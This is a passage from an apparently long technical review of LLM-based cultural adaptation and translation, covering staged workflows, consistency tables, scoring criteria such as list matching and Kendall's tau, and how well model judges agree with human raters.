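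Passing did not guarantee a good translation, though. One Chinese sentence calls women stubborn, using a word made up of the characters for "heart" and "eye". The model correctly chose "stubbornness" over "eyes in one's heart", but then translated the sentence as "Women are all heart-eyed".

The quiz probably overstates what models know, because recognising a good translation is easier than thinking of one. GPT-4o also had to make each wrong option seriously misleading, so a model could often find the answer by elimination. Still, *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) reports a similar gap in ordinary conversation. Its test conversations contain two indirect clues to the user's culture and end with a practical question, such as what temperature a thermometer shows.

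Yuan and colleagues first asked the model to list the culture-specific items in a sentence, explain them and recommend translations. They then gave this list back to the model and asked for the full translation. They report consistent improvements in contextual accuracy and cultural adaptation, and conclude that models partly fail to use knowledge they have.

The size of the improvement is unclear because the published results can be read in two ways. If the columns compare translations with and without the extra stage, contextual accuracy rose by about 0.7 to 0.8 points, which would be a large effect. But the column headings are the same as those used for passing and failing the quiz. If they mean the same thing here, Qwen2.5-32B gained about 0.3 points on items it passed, and Llama-3-8B gained nothing. The second reading seems more likely, since Llama's scores for contextual accuracy almost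 exactly match its earlier ones. Listing the items first takes little extra work and gives a person something to check, so it is worth doing even if the gain is small.

### Supplying what the model lacks

When a model lacks information, the adapter or a piece of software can look it up and add it to the prompt, which is called retrieval. *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation* (2025) lists translation systems that draw on knowledge bases, ordinary documents and search engines. Its own method, RASTA, retrieves examples in the target language so that the model can match their style. Evidence from translation may not carry over to adapting a comedy. Retrieval could confirm that a bindi doesn't break or that Eid falls in March this year, but it is less likely to find a sweet that would be funny as a doorstop.

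A test with models from 2026 shows how much missing context can matter. In *Beyond Words Alone*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had 17 model configurations translate 498 Chinese social media posts into English, with and without the accompanying pictures. In one post, a Chinese word that normally means a type of camera refers to a one-handed backhand, which is obvious only from a photograph of tennis. Other posts depend on slang, such as a phrase that literally means avoiding lightning but is used to warn people off a bad product.

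A judge model trained on human ratings scored the translations from 0 to 3. Adding the picture raised the average score by 0.28 points on posts that depended on it, but by only 0.05 on posts that depended on slang alone. Random pictures gave no comparable gain. The gap between the two kinds of post is partly due to selection, because Li and colleagues chose many of the posts by checking that a picture improved a Gemini model's translation. A more informative result is that posts needing both the picture and knowledge of slang remained harder even when the model received a written description of the picture, so telling the model what the picture showed did not solve the cultural part of the problem.

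GPT-5.6-Sol translated 72.1% of the posts effectively from the text alone and 81.1% with pictures. Gemini-3.1-Pro did best, translating 82.7% effectively with pictures at both its high and low settings. Those settings appear to control how long the model reasons; if so, extra reasoning didn't change the rate. Even the best system failed on about one post in six. *Be My Cheese?* (2026) tested slightly older models on culturally nuanced text, and its top model also fell short of full marks, with raters giving GPT-5 2.10 out of 3.

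### Working in stages

A staged workflow extends the two-stage remedy to a whole scene. The model first lists the culture-specific items and what each one does in the scene. It then proposes substitutions, rewrites the scene using them and revises the result. Zheng and colleagues' meme system works roughly like this. The main practical advantage is that a person can reject a bad substitution before the model rewrites the scene. Striking soan papdi off a list of possible doorstops takes seconds, but once the scene is written, the person also has to repair Jay's reply.

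Yamada's prototype starts even earlier, by having the model draft a brief under ten headings, including audience, things to preserve, things to localise and open questions. The user edits the draft and has to approve it before translation begins. The system then analyses the text, builds a prompt, translates and checks the result against the brief.

In the checking stage, a model marks each error as critical, major or minor, and the program calculates a score:

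score = −25 × critical errors − 5 × major errors − 1 × minor errors

By default, a translation passes if it scores −2 or higher, so two minor errors are acceptable but one major error requires revision. The system allows at most two rounds, because earlier research found that models correcting their own work soon stop improving it and may make it worse. Taylor and colleagues' pun translator also gained very little from revision.

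Yamada has not yet tested whether this produces better translations, and calls the checking stage the weakest part because the same family of models writes and marks the work. The error types include accuracy, fluency, terminology and style, but none covers a joke that has stopped being funny, so someone adapting comedy would need to add one and count it as major.

Some evidence suggests that dividing the work helps. Yamada cites TransAgents, a system with six roles including translator, localiser and proofreader. Readers preferred its translations of long literary texts to both those GPT-4 produced in one call and the human reference translations. *CHORUS* (2026) gave professional translators a set of specialised agents, each responsible for a different aspect of quality. The translators finished 33.8% faster than with a GPT-5.3 chat window and produced better translations. CHORUS also adjusts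 its agents to translators' edits as they work, so the division of labour may account for only part of the gain.

### Correcting against a checklist

*MET* used a fuller process for its moral dilemmas, with people revising the model's output. The researchers told Qwen3-32B to adapt every name, preserve the values in conflict and write one sentence for each original sentence, because the model tended to summarise. Native speakers then corrected each dilemma against a checklist, or marked it "redo" if it had too many problems. Next, the researchers translated the corrected versions back into English to look for details that hadn't been adapted, such as a company that was still American, and discussed these with the native speakers. Finally, the researchers dropped the dilemmas that still didn't fit, 15 in Malay and 68 in Hindi.

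Besides cultural items, the checklist covers whether the story makes sense, stays on its subject, keeps its meaning and sounds natural. It also includes whether later parts still fit earlier ones. For example, if a dilemma about racism becomes one about discrimination against an ethnic minority, the action the character is considering has to change too. The equivalent check for a sitcom is whether each reply still answers the line before it.

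*MET* doesn't report how much the native speakers changed or how good the dilemmas were before and after, so it can't show how much their checking helped. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026), a review of more than 50 papers, finds that results tend to improve when native speakers or local raters take part. Back-translation is a useful extra check for an adapter who can't read the target language, but it won't show whether a joke is funny. For an adaptation within English, the adapter can skip back-translation and search the text directly for American names.

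### Keeping a long text consistent

Models that adapt one scene at a time do not carry their choices over to the next, so names that are acceptable within each scene can be inconsistent across a series. In Singh and colleagues' examples, Llama-2 70B keeps Paul's name in the scene about the broken watch but calls him Raj in the scene about the noodles and Rohan in the one where Franny discusses him. Llama-3 8B gives the name Rohan both to Paul, whom Monica is seeing, and to Paolo, whom Rachel is seeing, so viewers of the whole series would think that the two women were dating the same man.

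*MET* avoids this by adapting all the descriptions of a character together and requiring the same name throughout. Yamada's system handles longer texts in chunks. With each new chunk, it includes a list of established names and terms, a summary of 50 to 150 words, and the previous chunk in both languages. In informal trials, the list kept recurring names consistent.

An adaptation needs a fuller table of decisions because substitutions introduce new facts. The table for the scene with Maya and Jay might begin like this.

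| Original | Indian version | What later scenes must respect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cleveland, where Maya's parents live | Nagpur | It never snows there |
| Thanksgiving | Diwali | It falls in October or November, and nobody roasts a turkey |
| The fruitcake that Dad used as a doorstop | The soan papdi that came back as a gift | The sweet is unwanted, not heavy |
| Walmart | DMart | Jay goes there because it is cheap |
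| Pizza | Pizza | Leave it alone |

The model can propose new rows after each scene, but a person should approve them, since a bad entry will spread through every later episode. The table and the brief then go into the prompt for the next scene. Suppose a snowstorm traps Jay at Maya's parents' house in a later episode. The first row lets the adapter spot the problem before the model writes anything and cancel Jay's train instead.

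## Criteria and measures for judging an adaptation

An adaptation has no single right answer, so comparing a model's version with one approved version would penalise good choices. Older translation measures make this kind of comparison. BLEU, for example, counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation. In *From Words to Worlds* (2026), BLEU and three other standard measures correlated only weakly with people's judgments of whether a translation had expressed a cultural reference correctly. They would probably do even worse on adaptations, where one good version might use Diwali and another Pongal.

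Researchers have therefore tried scoring an adaptation against its aims, counting what the model changed, and checking the replacements against a list.

### Five criteria

Singh and colleagues derived five criteria from the aims of adaptation. Degree of localisation is about how familiar the text feels to its readers. Absence of offence and absence of stereotype are about whether it respects their sensitivities. Content preservation is about whether it keeps the original's message and feeling, and naturalness is about whether the replacements look forced. The table summarises how their instructions to the model judge describe the best and worst scores.

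| Criterion | Best score | Worst score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Localisation | 5: shows a deep understanding of Indian customs, language and manners | 1: reflects nothing of Indian culture and still reads as foreign |
| Naturalness | 5: the conversation flows and makes sense | 1: the dialogue is out of place or nonsensical |
| Content preservation | 5: the message, humour and emotional effect survive | 1: the original content is lost or severely distorted |
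| Offence | 1: nothing offensive | 5: highly offensive and disrespectful in an Indian setting |
| Stereotype | 1: no stereotypes | 5: a highly stereotypical picture of India or its people |

Lower scores are better on the offence and stereotype scales, unlike on the others. The localisation scale also treats more localisation as better. That suits an experiment that prompts for a thoroughly Indian version, but Singh and colleagues acknowledge that many applications call for adapting only some items.

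Criteria are most useful when each measures something different. Here, the definition of offence includes spreading harmful stereotypes, so a judge could penalise a single cliché under two headings. Sahoo and colleagues' scales for mathematics problems overlap much more. On their "language fluency" scale, a text with no Indian expressions scores 0, even if the English is perfect. On their "mathematical integrity" scale, a problem with correct arithmetic that fits the cultural context poorly scores only 2 out of 5, so a model can lose marks for mathematics without making a mathematical mistake. The third scale is for cultural relevance, so all three partly measure localisation.

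### Counting the items that changed

The simplest measure in the *Friends* study uses the culture-specific items that annotators had already marked in the scripts. A program searches each adapted dialogue for those items, allowing for small differences in spelling, and calculates:

percentage of items edited = 100 − percentage of annotated items still found in the output

If the scripts contain 100 marked items and 55 of them are still in the adaptation, the model has edited 45%. This is easy to calculate and needs no judge, but it counts a perfect replacement, a terrible one and a deletion equally, so a blank page would score 100%.

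It can also miss real changes. One model kept the words "gumball ring" and added "It's not even a real diamond!" The program would still find the phrase and count it as unedited, although the line now has an extra joke.

Llama-2 70B edited 45% of the items, Llama-3 70B edited 79.7% and Llama-3 8B edited 82.8%. The models edited items at foreignness level 3 more often than those at level 2, as they should have. They edited ecological items, such as places and animals, most often.

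### Rating each change

The next measure looks at individual edits, including edits to things that the annotators hadn't marked. Mixtral, the judge model, rated each change on three scales:

- Correctness is 1 if the change makes sense in the conversation and 0 if it doesn't.
- Localisation is 2 for something specifically Indian, 1 for something that would suit readers almost anywhere, and 0 for something that still feels foreign.
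- Offence is 1 if the change introduces offensive content and 0 if it doesn't.

Correctness scores hardly separated the models, because Mixtral rated nearly every edit correct. Localisation scores separated them better, with 72.4% of Llama-3 70B's edits earning a 2, compared with 52.8% for Llama-2 70B and 45.4% for Llama-3 8B. The published average for Llama-3 8B is 1.55, but the breakdown of its scores gives about 1.45. Correcting the average moves the model from second place to last.

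When a model makes many edits, the percentage marked offensive can understate how much offensive material a viewer would encounter. Mixtral marked 0.30% of Llama-3 8B's edits as offensive and 0.43% of Llama-2 70B's, but Llama-3 8B made almost four times as many edits. The percentages correspond to about 37 offensive edits by Llama-3 8B and 14 by Llama-2 70B in the same 1,110 dialogues.

### Rating the whole dialogue

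For the broadest measure, Mixtral took the original and adapted dialogues together as input and scored the adaptation from 1 to 5 on each of the five criteria, with an explanation. The table gives the average scores over all dialogues.

| Measure | Llama-2 70B | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Items edited | 45% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| Number of edits | 3,256 | 12,177 | 5,747 |
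| Localisation (5 is best) | 3.53 | 4.36 | 4.44 |
| Naturalness (5 is best) | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.05 |
| Content preservation (5 is best) | 4.56 | 4.03 | 4.27 |
| Offence (1 is best) | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Stereotype (1 is best) | 1.18 | 1.62 | 1.37 |

Singh and colleagues treat correctness as the edit-level counterpart of naturalness, but Llama-2 70B had the lowest share of correct edits and the highest naturalness score. The number of edits probably explains this. Llama-2 70B made about three edits per dialogue, while Llama-3 8B made about eleven, and that many edits can make a conversation sound odd even if each one makes sense on its own.

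### The trade-off

Llama-2 70B, which made the fewest changes, scored best on naturalness, content preservation and stereotype, and worst on localisation. Singh and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of changes. An unchanged line keeps its original wording and content, so good scores for naturalness and content preservation don't by themselves show that a model adapts text well.

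A model that returned every script unchanged would score 5 for naturalness and content preservation and 1 for stereotype. It would also score 1 for offence if nothing in the original offended Indian viewers. Only its localisation score, also 1, would show that it had not adapted the scripts.

Averaging the scores would mostly hide these differences. If we reverse the offence and stereotype scales so that 5 is always best, the five scores average 4.48 for Llama-3 70B, 4.44 for Llama-2 70B, 4.35 for Llama-3 8B and 4.20 for the untouched scripts. The untouched scripts are then only 0.15 behind Llama-3 8B's adaptations. The two 70B models differ by only 0.04, although one localised far more and the other stayed closer to the original.

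Yuan and colleagues average five criteria in CanMT, which also hides differences between translations. GPT-4o's overall score is about 5.0 with either the communicative or the semantic prompt, but the communicative translations score 0.42 points higher for naturalness and 0.24 lower for fidelity. A publisher choosing between the prompts would need to see the separate scores.

The trade-off does not always hold, since a stronger model can apparently localise more while doing less damage. Llama-3 70B beat Llama-3 8B on all five criteria while editing nearly as many of the marked items. It made fewer than half as many edits in total, so it seems to have been better at leaving the rest of the text alone.

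### How the criteria moved together

Three models are too few to establish a trade-off, so Singh and colleagues also checked whether it appeared among the dialogues that each model had adapted. They used Kendall's tau, which measures how far two sets of scores put the same things in the same order. Suppose a judge scores four versions of a scene like this:

| Version | Localisation | Naturalness |
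| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 2 |

The four versions make six pairs. In the pair B and C, the version with more localisation is also more natural, so the two criteria agree. In the other five pairs, the more localised version is less natural, so they disagree. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total:

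τ = (1 − 5) / 6 = −0.67

A tau of 1 means that the two criteria always give the same order, −1 that they always give opposite orders, and 0 that they give the same order as often as the opposite one. Scores from 1 to 5 produce many ties, which the usual version of the formula adjusts for.

For Llama-2 70B, more localised dialogues tended to be less natural and more stereotypical. Content preservation and naturalness were strongly correlated. For Llama-3 70B, localisation and naturalness were not correlated, which is desirable in adaptation.

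Singh and colleagues call any tau of 0.3 or more strong, but without ties, a tau of 0.3 means that two criteria put only 65% of pairs in the same order. Mixtral also gave all five scores in a single answer, so its overall assessment of a dialogue could have raised or lowered several of them together. This might explain part of the link between naturalness and content preservation, but it wouldn't explain why localisation and naturalness moved in opposite directions for Llama-2 70B.

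### Matching replacements against a list

Sahoo and colleagues avoid asking a judge for an opinion. Their adaptation score is the share of a model's replacements that appear in the DIWALI dataset of 8,817 Indian items. The calculation has four steps:

1. The model returns the adapted text together with a list of what it replaced, such as "muffins" with "parathas".
2. A program removes capitals and punctuation from each replacement and looks for an exact match in the dataset.
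3. If it finds none, it looks for an approximate match, meaning an item that scores at least 80 out of 100 for similarity of spelling, regardless of word order.
4. It divides the number of matches by the number of replacements.

In their example, a model changes muffins to paratha, Christmas to Diwali and beer to ginseng. Paratha and Diwali are in the dataset and ginseng is not, so the score is 2/3.

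Approximate matching allows for plurals and variant spellings, which Indian words in English often have, but it also produces some false matches. "Karen" and "Karan" score exactly 80, so if the dataset contains the Indian name Karan, the program would accept Karen as Indian.

The result depends heavily on the list. Sahoo and colleagues scored Llama-2 7B's mathematics problems by exact match and got 0.855 with DIWALI, 0.028 with an older collection called CANDLE and 0.005 with another called DOSA. They conclude that DIWALI is better at detecting adaptation. Some of the older entries were poor, since CANDLE listed "Light" and "Africa" as Indian rituals. But DIWALI also includes people's names, which none of CANDLE's five headings for India covers. Nearly every school mathematics problem has a name in it, so names may account for much of the difference. Scoring the same texts without the names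 would show whether they do.

### Good numbers for a broken joke

The scene with Maya and Jay shows that we can learn little about comedy from these counts. The Indian version changes five of the six culture-specific items, keeping only the pizza, so the percentage of items edited is 83%. Singh and colleagues would not count the pizza because its foreignness level is 1, which would raise the figure to 100%.

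Of the five replacements, only DMart would be missing from a standard list, so the adaptation score is 4/5, or 0.80.

Both scores look good, at 83% and 0.80, even though the doorstop joke no longer works. Having Maya's aunt give the soan papdi back would fix the joke without changing either score. The scores would also stay the same if Jay wore an ordinary kurta and the dinner were in glamorous Mumbai, although two more lines would lose their point. The scene doesn't need the pizza replaced with samosas, but that change would raise the scores to 100% and 0.83.

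Rating each edit could reveal the problem, because a judge who knows the sweet would mark that replacement as incorrect. But the other four edits would still be correct, and all five would get the highest score for localisation.

### The list measure against human ratings

In the DIWALI study, Sahoo and colleagues had seven models adapt 1,319 school mathematics problems, using an English prompt. Five people from different Indian states then rated 50 of each model's adaptations for cultural relevance on a scale from 0 to 5.

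| Model | Exact match | Approximate match | Human rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.933 | 0.489 | 0.75 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.855 | 0.615 | 2.32 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.672 | 0.253 | 1.93 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.635 | 0.393 | 1.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.605 | 0.400 | 2.68 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.563 | 0.445 | 2.24 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.479 | 0.642 | 2.53 |

The program removed the exact matches before computing the approximate ones, so the two columns have different denominators and can add up to more than 1.

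Llama-3.2-1B has the highest exact-match score but by far the lowest human rating. Exact matching orders five of the 21 pairs of models the same way as the human ratings and 16 the opposite way, for a tau of −0.52. Tau is still negative without Llama-3.2-1B, at −0.33, so that model alone does not account for the disagreement. Approximate matching agrees better with the human ratings, with a tau of 0.33. With only seven models, any of these values could be due to chance, but they give no reason to treat a high exact-match score as a sign of good adaptation.

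The scores can differ this much because the program checks only the replacements that a model lists. If a model changes "Billy" to "Ramesh", leaves everything else American and lists that one change, it scores 1.00. On the human scale, changing only the names normally earns 2 out of 5.

A model can score lower for adapting a text more thoroughly. The prompt in the DIWALI study includes a sample answer that changes John to Ramesh, muffins to parathas and $10 to ₹830. Converting the price is correct, and the prompt requires it, but the dataset has no category for sums of money. Unless the researchers excluded prices, the sample answer would score about 0.67, because only two of its three changes would count.

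The program also checks whether a word is Indian, not whether it makes sense. The instructions for the human raters include a problem in which Dan plants rose bushes, each with 25 roses, and each rose has eight thorns. In a bad adaptation, Ramesh plants gulab jamun (a dessert), and each gulab jamun has eight thorns. The dataset contains entries like "Ramesh" and "gulab jamun", so the program could give this adaptation a perfect score, although the raters were supposed to give it 1.

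Llama-3.2-1B's average human rating of 0.75 means that many of its adaptations received 0, the score for no adaptation or mere transliteration. Presumably the model either listed very few replacements or listed some that its text didn't contain, since the program checks only the list. The 50 rated problems may also have been worse than the rest. A separate table of significance tests gives the model an exact-match score of 0.81 instead of 0.93, but the order of the seven models is the same.

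The human scale also has problems. It rates a nonsensical adaptation one point higher than an unchanged text, although a teacher could at least use the unchanged text. Its examples also conflict. Changing "Gretchen has 110 coins" to "Ramesh has 110 coins" illustrates a score of 2, because only the name has changed. Changing Harry and James to Rohan and Vijay in a problem about hours of sleep illustrates a perfect 5, because nothing else needed changing. But the coin problem needed no other changes either, so raters who followed that example would give low scores to adaptations that rightly changed only the names.

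The dataset is still a good way to find replacements that need a second look, but the share of matches should not be used as a grade. In the scene with Maya and Jay, the dataset would flag DMart, and a reviser could confirm in seconds that DMart is a real discount chain.

### Measuring without a list

Ohashi and Iyatomi (2026), in *Conceptual Cultural Index*, propose a measure of how specific a sentence is to one culture that doesn't require a list of that culture's items. A language model estimates how common the sentence's content is in each of several countries, from 0 to 1, and the program averages three runs. The index is the target country's score minus the average for the other countries. If a sentence gets 0.9 for India and an average of 0.2 elsewhere, its index is 0.7. An index near 0 means the content is about as common in the target country as elsewhere, and a negative index means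 it is more common elsewhere.

The index was tested on 200 sentences about Japanese culture and 200 general ones. With gpt-oss-20b, a randomly chosen Japanese sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen general one about 96% of the time. Asking that model how specific each sentence was to Japan worked just as well. For three of the four weaker models, the index was clearly better than asking directly.

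A sentence's score depends on the countries it is compared against. The median score for the Japanese sentences was 0.84 against 18 other large economies but 0.70 against China, South Korea and the United States, because Japan shares many customs with its neighbours. A line about Diwali would likewise score lower against Nepal than against Brazil.

Ohashi and Iyatomi did not test the index on adapted texts, where it would need to be used carefully because it measures how distinctive something is, while an adapter usually wants to know whether the audience will find it familiar. Pizza is common in India and in most of the comparison countries, so Jay's line about pizza would score near 0 even though it suits an Indian audience.

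### Scoring the jokes separately

Content preservation combines the message, the humour and the emotional effect in a single score, so a scene can keep its plot, lose its best joke and still get 4 out of 5. The problem gets worse with length. If a judge scored 200 lines separately and the score for one crucial joke fell from 5 to 1, the average would drop by only 0.02.

Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez (2026), in *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect*, found this effect in translations of five Soviet comedies by GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. To identify the important lines, they used an online poll of Russian-speaking fans, and scored how each translation handled the 71 quotations nominated most often. One is a rhymed boast by a man playing a wolf, which Opus 5.5 translated as "I know a thing or two about piglets". The translation is accurate, but it loses the rhyme and with it most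 of the humour.

Each model translated the films under six conditions, which differed in how much help the prompt gave, and a human evaluator ranked the conditions. When a model judge read the whole script, its ranking had an average Spearman correlation with the human ranking of −0.21 for GPT-6 Sol and −0.32 for Opus 5.5, on a scale from −1 to 1. When a judge scored only the chosen lines, the averages were 0.80 and 0.73. The comparison favours the line-by-line method, because the human evaluator had scored only those lines and the judge received an approved translation and an explanation of each. But an editor of comedy also cares about those lines, and can write similar explanations before the model starts work.

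### A scoring sheet

The sheet below keeps the five criteria separate and adds rows for the jokes and for basic failures. The judge in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) similarly gives one score for translation quality and another for how well the text suits its audience, and separately flags output that is missing or in the wrong language. The last two columns show illustrative scores for the scene with Maya and Jay before and after the repair.

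| Row | What to record | Soan papdi as a doorstop | Soan papdi given back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic checks | Pass or fail: right language, right speakers, every line present | Pass | Pass |
| Localisation | 1 to 5, beside the level that the brief asks for | 5 (brief asks for 5) | 5 (brief asks for 5) |
| Naturalness | 1 to 5, and the weakest line | 4: nobody could use this sweet as a doorstop | 5 |
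| Content preservation | 1 to 5, and what has gone | 3: the insult to Jay's gift | 4: the gift is unwanted but no longer hard |
| Key jokes | Works or broken, for each joke | Overdressing works; doorstop broken | Both work |
| Offence | Every line that might offend, and whom | None | None |
| Stereotype | Every line that relies on a cliché about the culture | None | None |
| Items kept | Each item and the reason | Pizza: familiar in India | Pizza: familiar in India |
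| Replacements not on a list | Each one, and whether it fits | DMart: fits | DMart: fits |

The adapter should fill in the brief's localisation level and the list of key jokes before seeing any output, because they may otherwise decide afterwards that a lost joke wasn't important. At least two people from the target culture should score localisation separately. When Zhao and colleagues had evaluators rate several qualities of adapted memes, the evaluators disagreed most about cultural fit, with averages ranging from 3.39 to 4.57.

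Each row needs its own minimum score, and a scene that falls below any of them goes back for revision. A broken key joke is enough to send a scene back, even if the scene scores well on every other row. For a whole series, the editor can count how many scenes fail each row. Knowing that nine scenes have a broken joke is more useful than knowing that the average score is 4.4, because the editor can have those scenes fixed.

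## How far model judges and human raters can be relied on

Two people can score one scene in a few minutes, but an experiment produces far too many scenes to score this way. The three models in the *Friends* study made a total of 21,180 edits. Checking each for one minute would take a person about 350 hours, and they would still have to rate the whole dialogues. A model judge is much cheaper, and researchers can run it again whenever they change a prompt. Singh and colleagues believe nothing replaces human evaluation, but say it costs too much to do on a large scale across many cultures.

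A model judge's scores are useful only if they resemble those of the people it stands in for. Several studies have compared the two, and their results seem contradictory at first.

### Agreement in the *Friends* study

Singh and colleagues had their three annotators score 100 randomly chosen dialogues adapted by Llama-2 70B, using the same criteria as Mixtral, the judge. The table gives Kendall's tau between the annotators' average score and Mixtral's. The last column shows the share of dialogue pairs that the annotators and Mixtral would rank in the same order if there were no ties.

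| Criterion | Tau | Pairs in the same order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naturalness | 0.63 | 82% |
| Localisation | 0.60 | 80% |
| Stereotype | 0.47 | 74% |
| Content preservation | 0.39 | 70% |
| Offence | 1.00 | 100% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that Mixtral's scores are reliable when the target culture is India. This seems fair for naturalness and localisation, but the figure for content preservation, the criterion that includes humour, is much weaker.

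The perfect result for offence is very weak evidence that Mixtral and the raters agree. Mixtral's average offence score for this model was 1.01, barely above the minimum of 1, so a sample of 100 dialogues probably contained about one with a higher score. Tau would be 1.00 if Mixtral and the raters both scored only that dialogue above 1, but −0.01 if they each chose a different one. A proper test needs a sample with many offensive lines, which someone would have to collect or write on purpose.

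The sample also came only from the model that changed the text least. Singh and colleagues didn't check Mixtral's scores for the other two models against human ratings, or test whether people would rank the three models in the same order. They also don't report how well the raters agreed with each other. If the raters disagreed about content preservation, 0.39 might be as high as any judge could reach.

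Singh and colleagues conclude that models often struggle to reason about cultural objects and that the original message is often lost as a result. No one checked Mixtral's ratings of individual edits, and they are hard to reconcile with this conclusion. Mixtral marked only about 64 of the 21,180 edits (0.3%) as incorrect. Either it missed most of the mistakes or the conclusion rests on a few memorable ones.

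The judge probably missed many bad edits. Its instructions asked for a yes or no, without an explanation, on whether each edit made sense in the conversation. "Bikano is a strong brand" could pass that test even though it loses Joey's argument about the sailor. Singh and colleagues present that line as an ordinary example, not a failure. Many other edits only swap one name for another, which is hard to get wrong, so even if mistakes in the jokes were common enough to do damage, they would be a small share of all edits.

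### Generous judges in the DIWALI study

Sahoo and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about model judges. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, scored the adapted mathematics problems from 0 to 5 for cultural relevance. The table compares the models' average scores with those of the five human raters.

| Model that adapted the problems | People | Llama judge | Mistral judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
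| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.68 | 3.18 | 3.25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.53 | 3.24 | 3.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.32 | 3.07 | 3.29 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.24 | 3.56 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.98 | 3.40 | 3.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.93 | 3.15 | 3.20 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.75 | 2.71 | 3.21 |

Both judges scored every model higher than people did, by 0.50 to 2.46 points. The gap was largest for Llama-3.2-1B, whose adaptations people considered close to worthless. The Mistral judge gave that model the highest marks of the seven models for language fluency and mathematical integrity.

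Sahoo and colleagues suspect that the judges give too much credit for simple name changes. The prompt may also have raised the scores. It ended with a sample answer that gave 5 on all three scales, with a sentence of praise for each, and an instruction to follow that format with the judge's own scores. Small models may well give scores close to those in such an example.

Some of the gap could come from the human raters, whose instructions gave conflicting examples for name changes. But this can't explain the scores for Llama-3.2-1B.

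Both judges were among the seven models being assessed, so each also rated its own adaptations. Bias towards their own output doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Both judges ranked Mistral-7B first, and the Llama judge ranked its own adaptations fourth, although human raters had ranked them first.

### Whether the two results conflict

The *Friends* study used tau, which ignores the level of the scores, while the DIWALI study compared averages. If a judge gave every dialogue one point more than people did, its tau with them would still be 1, but its average would be a full point too high. Mixtral could therefore score as generously as the smaller judges and still have done well in the *Friends* study.

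The DIWALI judges also seem to have ranked models poorly. The Llama judge put 13 of the 21 pairs of models in the same order as people did (tau = 0.24), and the Mistral judge did so for 12 (tau = 0.14). Seven models are again too few to rule out chance. The Mistral judge also barely distinguished between the models, as its average scores span less than 0.2 points, compared with almost 2 for people.

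There are other plausible reasons for the difference. Mixtral is larger than either DIWALI judge. A sitcom dialogue also gives a judge more material to assess than a mathematics problem in which only a name and a snack have changed. Ranking seven models by their average scores is also a different task from ranking 100 dialogues by one model.

Neither study settles the matter, because Singh and colleagues don't give the average human scores and Sahoo and colleagues don't correlate judge and human scores problem by problem. The results are therefore compatible, but neither supports taking a judge's score at face value. Llama-3 70B's score of 4.44 for localisation is evidence that it localised more than Llama-2 70B, but not that Indian viewers would find the result nearly perfect.

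### How well people agree with one another

A model judge can hardly be expected to agree with people more than they agree with each other. Yuan and colleagues measured both kinds of agreement for CanMT. In each of the 12 language directions, two professional bilingual annotators independently scored 100 translations. The table gives tau between the two annotators, and between their average score and that of the judge, GPT-5-nano, with and without a published translation for reference.

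| Criterion | Two people | Judge with reference | Judge without reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contextual accuracy | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Cultural adaptation | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Functional equivalence | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Fidelity | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Naturalness | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

The judge appears to be about as good as a second professional, but two of Yuan and colleagues' choices favour it. When they tested the judge, they left out translations on which the two people differed by more than two points, but they kept those translations when they compared the people with each other. They also compared the judge with an average of two scores, which is steadier than either score alone.

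Pairs of professionals agreed with each other at a tau of 0.42 to 0.49, which means that, without ties, two professionals put only 71% to 75% of pairs in the same order. One translator's opinion is therefore an unreliable basis for choosing between two good versions of a scene.

Model judges are also inconsistent between runs. When GPT-5-nano scored about 1,400 translations a second time, tau between its old and new scores was only 0.56 to 0.64. Tau with GPT-5-nano's original scores was almost as high for Grok-4.1, at 0.54 to 0.58, and lower for DeepSeek-V3.2, at 0.38 to 0.49. Averaging several runs should remove some of this noise, but it won't remove a preference that the judge shows every time.

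### What a reference adds

Yuan and colleagues call reference translations essential for judging. The gain in their test was modest (0.02 to 0.05) but appeared on all five criteria. A reference helps most obviously when an idiom has an established equivalent that the judge might not think of.

In adaptation, a reference can also mislead, because the version under review may be better. One example is the wolf's boast about piglets in the Soviet comedies that Zamaraeva and colleagues studied. The approved English version doesn't rhyme, because the people and models preparing it never found a good rhyme. After reading an explanation of the joke, Claude Opus 5.5 rhymed "gruff" with "stuff" and kept the mock menace. A judge that rewarded similarity to the approved version would have marked that version down.

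It is safer to give the judge a note on what the line has to do, and to present any reference as one acceptable answer. For the wolf, the note could be that the boast must rhyme and sound like a nursery villain trying to be frightening. For Jay's doorstop, it could be that the gift must be unwanted and his reply must answer the insult.

### What automatic methods miss

Zamaraeva and colleagues also tested neural metrics in their November 2026 study. These models are trained to predict translation quality, and the versions tested need no reference. Their scores did not follow human judgment even on the famous lines alone, where the model judge with references and explanations had done well. So restricting the evaluation to the right lines isn't enough, and the judge probably also needs an explanation of what makes each line effective.

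Finding those lines is also difficult. Zamaraeva and colleagues relied on fan polls with 264 to 530 participants per film. Software that predicts which passages are hard to translate did not find the lines the fans had chosen, but current models with web search found most of them. A new sitcom has no such polls, so the writer or editor has to list the lines.

In the research reviewed, some metrics and smaller model judges preferred literal translations of idioms to idiomatic ones, and model judges may penalise creative solutions in literature. For comedy, both tendencies would give the duller version a higher score. Models also tend to favour their own output, so the judge should not be from the same model family as the model that adapted the text.

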